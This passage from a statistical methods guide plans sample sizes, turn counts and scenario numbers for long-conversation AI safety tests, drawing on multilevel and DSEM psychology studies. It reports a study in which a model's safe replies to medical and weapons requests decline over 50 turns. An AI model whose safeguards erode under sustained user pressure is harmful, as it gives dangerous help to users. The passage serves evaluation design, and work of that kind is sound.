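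Long conversations also require more computation per reply, because the model processes the whole history each time. Over 50 turns it processes 1,275 turns' worth of text, compared with 210 over 20 turns. The nine long conversations therefore involve almost three times as much processing as the 19 shorter ones, unless the software stores its earlier calculations.

The last column of the table corrects for two optimistic assumptions in the formula. The formula treats the spread of slopes as known, but the tester has to estimate it from the same few conversations, which raises the requirements to 96, 21 and 11. The formula also assumes that the noise is independent from turn to turn. An autocorrelation of 0.5 multiplies the noise term by about 1.9 for 10 turns, 2.4 for 20 and 2.8 for 50. The requirement still rises most for the shortest conversations, because noise makes up most of their variance.

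Detecting a difference between two models' average slopes takes twice as many conversations from each model as detecting a difference of the same size between one model's average slope and a fixed value, because both averages are uncertain.

If judging is expensive, the tester can score only some of the turns. Portland State University guidance on sample size cites Raudenbush's point that wider spacing between measurements increases power. In a 20-turn conversation, the first five and last five replies carry 88% of the information about a straight line's slope, but they would reveal little about a bend in the middle. The same guidance warns that curved trends may need far more measurements than straight ones and suggests planning for perhaps twice as many cases and time points.

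### Differences between trends

A tester may also want to know whether safety behaviour declines faster in some conversations than in others. Longer conversations help much more with this question. With 10 turns, noise accounts for 92% of the variance in the fitted slopes, so real differences are hard to see. In the same example, if the size of the noise is known, detecting any difference between the slopes takes about 1,600 conversations of 10 turns, 40 of 20 turns or four of 50 turns.

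Measuring how much the slopes differ requires more conversations, no matter how long each one is. Even if nine slopes were measured perfectly, an estimated standard deviation of 0.05 would have a 95% interval of 0.034 to 0.096. With 100 slopes, the interval would be 0.044 to 0.058.

With an autocorrelation of 0.5, the fitted slopes of 20-turn conversations have 2.4 times the variance they would have with independent noise. Real differences in slope with a τ of 0.05 would raise the variance to only 1.7 times the independent-noise level. A tester who ignored autocorrelation would therefore probably conclude that conversations decline at different rates, even if they all had the same slope.

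### Scenarios

The calculations so far concern conversations from one scenario. For a claim about a wider set of requests, the tester also has to allow for differences between scenarios. The variance of an average score is then:

(scenario variance)/S + (conversation variance)/N + (turn variance)/(N × T)

S is the number of scenarios and N is the total number of conversations, divided equally among them. Suppose the three variances are 0.25, 0.25 and 1:

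| Design | Replies | Scenario part | Conversation part | Turn part | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 scenarios, 5,000 conversations, 50 turns | 250,000 | 0.12500 | 0.00005 | 0.000004 | 0.35 |
| 30 scenarios, 150 conversations, 10 turns | 1,500 | 0.00833 | 0.00167 | 0.00067 | 0.10 |

The smaller study has less than a third of the larger study's standard error, with 0.6% of the replies. More conversations can't bring the larger study's standard error below 0.35, because almost all of it comes from generalising from only two scenarios. For a claim about those two scenarios alone, that part of the error would drop out and the standard error would be 0.007.

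Salmani and Lewis used about the same design as the larger study, with 5,000 long conversations per model from two requests. At turn 51, 28% of GPT-OSS-20B's replies to the medical request and 38% of its replies to the weapons request were safe. If the conversations are independent, each figure has a standard error of about one percentage point. But the average of the two, 33%, has a standard error of five points as an estimate of the safe-reply rate for harmful requests in general. With only two requests, a 95% confidence interval extends 12.7 standard errors either side of the average, so it covers rates from 0% to 97%.

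Salmani and Lewis acknowledge that they set out to show that safety can decline over long conversations and did not estimate how common this is across harmful requests. The same number of conversations, spread over more requests, could have answered both questions. If safety rates differ between requests with a standard deviation of 15 points, testing two requests gives a standard error of 10.6 points for the average. Spreading 5,000 conversations over 100 requests reduces it to 1.6 points.

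The most economical number of conversations per scenario depends on how much a new scenario costs relative to a conversation. With the variances above and 10 turns, the tester can find this number by dividing the cost of a scenario by the cost of a conversation, multiplying by 1.4 and taking the square root. If writing and checking a scenario costs as much as running 20 conversations, the result is about five conversations per scenario. If a scenario costs no more than a conversation, it is most economical to run each scenario only once.

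Using the same scenarios for every model makes comparisons more precise. In the design with 30 scenarios, the difference between two models has a standard error of 0.15 if each model gets its own scenarios. The standard error falls to 0.09 if both models get the same scenarios and the scenarios' effects on the two models have a correlation of 0.8.

Slopes can also vary between scenarios. If this variation has a standard deviation of 0.05, on top of the variation between conversations, detecting the decline of 0.05 per turn requires at least ten scenarios, however many conversations each one produces. With one 20-turn conversation per scenario, a study needs 29 scenarios. A claim about requests in general therefore requires only eight more conversations than the 21 needed for a claim about a single scenario.

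### Carry-over

Carry-over is harder to plan for with a formula, because short conversations bias the estimate. Researchers therefore simulate many datasets with a known carry-over, fit the model to each and check how close the estimates are to the true value. *Number of Subjects and Time Points Needed for Multilevel Time Series Analysis* (Schultzberg and Muthén, 2018) is a standard reference for DSEM and reports simulations that vary the number of people, the number of measurements and the complexity of the model.

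*Protocol and preregistration for the CODEC project*, which plans a study of children's cognition, reports that adding people improved the estimates more than adding measurements. With 200 people and 15 measurements each, the estimated differences in variability averaged 88% of their true value over 500 repetitions. The protocol describes this as highly reliable, though it underestimates the differences by an average of 12%.

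Other researchers have taken different minimums from simulation guidelines because they asked different questions. *Impact of a Momentary Mindfulness Intervention on Rumination, Negative Affect* reports that Schultzberg and Muthén found little bias in within-person effects with 50 to 75 people and as many measurements. The mindfulness study ended with 91 people and about 63 measurements each. Its researchers dropped their questions about differences between people because they considered this probably too few to answer them.

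Schultzberg and Muthén also reported that models are harder to estimate well when a person's carry-over is used to predict something else. A safety team would have this problem if it wanted to know whether conversations with long-lasting lapses end in more harm.

All these results depend on the values the researchers simulated. According to *Two level DSEM* (song hye sun, 2020), one of Schultzberg and Muthén's models had an average carry-over of 0.2, with a variance between people of 0.04 that was not explained by a predictor. If a chatbot's lapses fade faster than that, the tester will need more data to detect the carry-over.

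Published studies give a range of planning figures:

- Victor, Christensen and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamic Regulatory Processes in the Transition From Suicidal Ideation to Action*, cite a simulation in which 100 people with 50 measurements each gave more than 80% power for moderate effects.
- *Illuminating the daily life experiences of adolescents with and without ADHD* gives 50 people and 10 measurements as the minimum for avoiding small-sample bias. Its researchers' own simulations supported 100 people and 50 measurements.
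- *The Detection of Acute Risk of Self-injury Project* expects 100 to 120 people to give 80% power for within-person effects of 0.07 to 0.09. It assumes that people answer 60% of the surveys.
- Bülow, van Roekel and colleagues (2022), in *Parent–adolescent interaction quality and adolescent affect*, calculated that 120 people with 20 measurements each would be enough to detect a cross-lagged effect of 0.08.

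The study by Bülow and colleagues shows how such a plan can fall short. They came close to their target, with 124 adolescents reporting an average of 18 interactions each. The estimated effect of parental warmth on positive mood about three hours later was 0.11, larger than the 0.08 they had planned for, but the interval included zero. A likely reason is that the effect varied greatly between families. Its unstandardised average was 0.09, with a standard deviation of about 0.5. Differences of that size account for most of the standard error, and measuring the same families more often wouldn't have reduced them.

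Bülow and colleagues also had too little data to study individual families. Only 11% of the lagged effects for single adolescents were statistically significant, which they attribute to low power. A tester with 18 turns per conversation will probably have similar difficulty identifying the conversations in which lapses persist.

Most AI safety tests have enough conversations for these methods but too few turns, usually between three and 16. In the forum post *How many assessment points (waves) in...*, Muthén (2019) says that dynamic structural equation modelling (DSEM) needs at least 10 time points and is intended for more than 20.

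A rough calculation shows what length contributes. Suppose carry-over averages 0.1 and varies between conversations with a standard deviation of 0.2. The numbers needed for 80% power are:

| Turns | Conversations to detect the average carry-over | Conversations to detect a predictor's correlation of 0.3 with carry-over |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 110 | 301 |
| 20 | 71 | 193 |
| 50 | 47 | 129 |

The figures for 10 turns are too optimistic because they leave out the bias in short conversations. Subtracting each conversation's observed average would bias the carry-over estimate by about −0.11, enough to cancel out a true carry-over of 0.1. The tester should check by simulation how much of this bias DSEM removes.

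The last column concerns differences in carry-over, such as whether lapses persist longer in conversations about medication. The figure there would be 85 if the tester knew each conversation's carry-over exactly. *Emotion regulation strategy use and daily levels of affective arousal, affective valence* reports a calculated power of only 60% for a standardised effect of 0.25, with 87 people measured 84 times each. Measuring every person perfectly would have raised the power for a simple correlation of that size to only about 65%, because the number of people also limits how well a study can detect differences between them.

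Carry-over may also depend on what happens during the conversation. For example, a lapse might persist only while the user keeps pushing. *Modeling within-level latent interaction effects in multilevel vector-autoregressive models* simulated interactions of this kind and found that sufficient power required either 100 people with 50 measurements each or 50 people with 100 each. With 25 measurements per person, the software failed to converge in up to about a third of the simulated datasets.

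### Safe/unsafe labels

Detecting a small shift in a model's tendency to be unsafe takes more replies with labels than with graded scores, and the penalty grows as unsafe replies become rarer. Under DSEM's threshold model for labels, it is:

| Unsafe replies | Extra data to detect a shift | Extra data to detect carry-over |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.6 times | 2.5 times |
| 10% | 2.9 times | 8.5 times |
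| 1% | 14 times | 190 times |

The penalty when measuring carry-over is the square of the penalty when measuring a shift, because the analyst has only labels, not graded scores, for both the current reply and the previous one. These figures apply to small effects and assume that the judge makes no mistakes. They suggest that testers studying carry-over should use graded scores if the judge can assign them reliably.

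Victor and colleagues ran a separate power simulation for yes/no outcomes, using a multilevel logistic regression with 100 people. Power was above 80% for standardised within-person effects as small as 0.1 if people answered at least 64% of 196 surveys, or about 12,500 answers in total. The simulation had only 100 runs, so an estimated power of 80% has a standard error of four percentage points. The listed assumptions also don't include how common the outcome was, which matters greatly for a behaviour as rare as a serious safety failure.

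### The turn of a break

Detecting that a model's behaviour has changed is easier than finding out when it changed. Averaging more turns lets a monitor detect smaller drops, but turns far from the drop add very little information about exactly when it happened. Even with known levels before and after a single drop and unlimited turns on both sides, the most likely turn is the correct one only 28% of the time when the drop equals one standard deviation of the noise. This rises to 64% for a drop of two standard deviations and 86% for three.

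Reducing the noise therefore helps more than extending the conversation. The tester can generate four replies at every turn, score all four and continue with one of them. Averaging the four scores halves the noise, so a drop of one standard deviation becomes a drop of two, and the chance of finding the exact turn where the drop occurs rises from 28% to 64%. Having several judges score the same reply reduces only the noise that comes from the judges.

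Published designs mostly deal with a change at a known time, such as the start of treatment. *Digitization of rehabilitation evaluation and activity monitoring using thermography* randomises the day on which patients begin an intervention, and plans for 50 patients with 21 daily measurements each. It cites a minimum of three to five measurements per phase, and evidence that 30 people with 20 measurements each give more than 80% power to detect a medium effect of half a standard deviation. A safety tester who inserts a warning or a probe at a random turn could use similar numbers. If the time of the change is unknown, these numbers are a starting point for simulation, because searching for the change adds uncertainty.

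### Rare failures

A tester may run a set of conversations and find no unsafe reply at all. If the true share of conversations with a failure is p, then n independent conversations will all be safe with probability (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% gives the 95% upper bound on the failure rate:

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If none of 100 conversations fails, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is 3%. The bound falls to 1% with 300 conversations and 0.1% with 3,000, so it is roughly three divided by the number of conversations. If one conversation fails, the tester needs about 470 conversations instead of 300 to keep the bound at 1%.

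Here n counts conversations, not turns. The bound applies only to conversations of the same length and kind as those tested, so 300 safe conversations of 10 turns don't bound the failure rate at turn 40. The bound is also higher if the judge misses some failures, rising from 1% to 1.25% if it detects only 80% of conversations with an unsafe reply.

The number of scenarios imposes a stricter limit. Suppose that some requests make a model fail almost every time and the rest never make it fail. Three hundred safe conversations from 30 scenarios would be consistent with failures on up to 9.5% of requests, because only the 30 scenarios count as independent. With two scenarios, the upper bound is 78%, however many conversations are run. To rule out rare failures, a tester should write as many scenarios as possible and run each one only a few times.

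Comparing two rare failure rates takes far more data than putting an upper bound on one. Distinguishing a model that fails in 1% of conversations from one that fails in 2% takes about 2,300 independent conversations from each model.

In survival analysis, power depends mainly on the number of first failures. A tester who assigns a safety instruction to half the conversations needs about 66 first failures across the two groups to detect that it halves the hazard. If 20% of all conversations fail, the study needs 330 conversations. This calculation assumes the instruction reduces the hazard by the same proportion at every turn.

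### Simulating the study first

The formulas leave out much of what happens in a real test, such as missing turns, scores bunched near the top of the scale and differences between scenarios. A simulation can include all of these. The Change Lab's *Post-Hoc Power Analysis for Multilevel Models in R* (2024) shows how to run one with two free packages, lme4 to fit the model and simr to simulate new data from it. It covers yes/no outcomes as well as scores, and plots how power changes as the number of people or measurements increases. For a long safety test, the procedure would be:

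1. Run a pilot, for example ten scenarios with three 20-turn conversations each.
2. Fit the planned model to the pilot data. Record the variation between scenarios, conversations and turns, the autocorrelation, and how often turns are missing.
3. Choose the smallest effect that would matter in practice, such as a decline of one point over 20 turns.
4. Generate an artificial dataset with that effect, the pilot's variances and the proposed numbers of scenarios, conversations and turns.
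5. Analyse it exactly as planned for the real data, and note whether the analysis detects the effect.
6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 at least 1,000 times. The share of detections is the power.
7. Repeat the simulation with no effect. If the analysis finds one much more than 5% of the time, it is unsound and the power figure is meaningless.
8. Change the design until it gives enough power at the lowest cost.

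With 1,000 repetitions, an estimated power of 80% has a standard error of 1.3 percentage points.

In step 3, the tester shouldn't simply use the effect found in the pilot, because a small pilot can greatly overestimate or underestimate it. The variances are uncertain too. Even with ten perfectly measured slopes, the true standard deviation could be anywhere from 0.7 to 1.8 times the estimate, so it is safer to repeat the simulation with larger variances than the pilot suggests.

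The simulated model also has to let slopes vary between conversations. The LMU Open Science Center's tutorial on simulating a trend begins with depression scores from a pilot and, for simplicity, a model that gives everyone the same slope. If a tester gave every conversation the same slope, the example at the start of this section would appear to need only 11 conversations of 20 turns, or a single conversation of 50 turns.

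Calculating a study's power from the effect it observed adds no information beyond the p-value. For example, a result with a p-value of exactly 0.05 always has a calculated power of about 50%. Simulations based on finished data are useful for planning the next study if the tester chooses the effect size independently of the observed effect.

### Multiple tests and preregistration

In a long safety test, the tester can compare every pair of models on every behaviour at every turn. Six models give 15 pairs. If there were no real differences and the tests were independent, there would be a 54% chance that at least one pair would appear to differ at the 5% threshold. Dividing the threshold by 15 lowers that chance to about 5% but raises the number of conversations needed by about 80%. A tester who plans such a correction should include it in the simulation.

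In *Resilience in advanced cancer patients who obtain a long-term response to immunotherapy*, Zwanenburg, van Roekel and colleagues (2025) tested whether traits such as optimism make cancer patients less sensitive to unpleasant events. When they put six traits into one DSEM, none had a significant effect. They then departed from their preregistered plan and tested each trait separately, which they describe as exploratory. Three of these tests gave significant results, with p-values of 0.016, 0.010 and 0.002, but only the last, for optimism, is below the Bonferroni threshold for six tests (0.05/6, or about 0.008).

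They also based their sample size on a calculation that didn't suit their model. They had preregistered a target of 70 patients using G*Power, a standard calculator, and noticed the problem while writing the paper. Guidelines for DSEM suggested at least 50 patients with the 112 measurements they had planned, and they ended with 61 patients. A simulation with the planned model would have revealed the mismatch before they collected any data.

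The same problem arises when an analyst fits a separate model to every conversation. *Idiographic Dynamics between Suicide Ideation and Depression, Anxiety and Posttraumatic Stress Symptoms* fitted three models to each participant's data and lowered the significance threshold to 0.005. At that threshold, testing for one effect in 200 conversations where it is absent would produce one false positive on average, compared with ten at the usual threshold of 0.05.

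Preregistration means publishing the plan before collecting the data. For a safety test that uses long conversations, the plan should name one main outcome and specify the scenarios, the number of turns, the judge and its version, the score that counts as unsafe, how missing turns will be handled, and the analysis. Researchers can report other comparisons as exploratory and check them with new conversations, which are much cheaper to generate than human participants are to recruit.

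When conversations cost little to run, a tester may be tempted to run a batch, check the p-value and run another batch if the result isn't significant. Checking after each of five equal batches, and stopping at the first significant result, raises the false-positive rate from 5% to 14%. The plan should therefore fix the number of conversations or use a stricter significance threshold for each check.

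Researchers can change a preregistered plan if they explain how. Bülow and colleagues list three departures from theirs. They added a simpler model, replaced p-values with credible intervals (the Bayesian counterpart of confidence intervals), and kept participants whose answers never varied. They report that none of the changes affected the results.

### A design for each question

The derived entries below use the example values in this section, and those that involve a statistical test target 80% power. The simulated entries come from studies of people, so each person corresponds to one conversation. Once testers have pilot data, they should replace both kinds of entry with results from their own simulations.

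| Question | Method | Minimum design | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the average score across requests? | Average with errors clustered by scenario | 30 scenarios, 5 conversations each, 10 turns, for a standard error of 0.10 | Derived |
| Do scores fall on average? | Multilevel growth curve | 29 scenarios, 1 conversation each, 20 turns | Derived, assuming independent noise |
| Do some conversations fall faster? | Growth curve with random slopes | 40 conversations of 20 turns from one scenario | Derived, assuming independent noise of known size |
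| Does the decline slow down or speed up? | Curved growth model | Twice the conversations and turns of a straight line | Rule of thumb (Portland State University) |
| Does a lapse carry over? | DSEM | 100 conversations of 50 turns for a moderate effect | Simulated (cited by Victor and colleagues) |
| Do the user and the model affect each other? | DSEM with cross-lagged paths | 120 conversations of 20 turns for one effect of 0.08 | Simulated (Bülow and colleagues) |
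| What explains differences in carry-over? | DSEM with a predictor of carry-over | 193 conversations of 20 turns or 129 of 50, for a correlation of 0.3 | Derived, ignoring bias |
| Does behaviour change after a known turn? | Piecewise growth curve | 30 conversations of 20 turns, for a drop of half a standard deviation | Simulated |
| At which turn does behaviour break? | Multilevel change-point model | The same, with at least 3 to 5 turns on each side of the break | Rule of thumb |
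| Does an instruction halve the hazard? | Discrete-time hazard model | 66 first failures | Derived |
| Is a failure rarer than 1%? | Zero-failure bound | 300 conversations without a failure, each from a different scenario | Derived |

A study with 100 scenarios and two 50-turn conversations per scenario would meet every minimum in the table except possibly the last two. It would produce 10,000 replies per model, about 4% of the number Salmani and Lewis scored.
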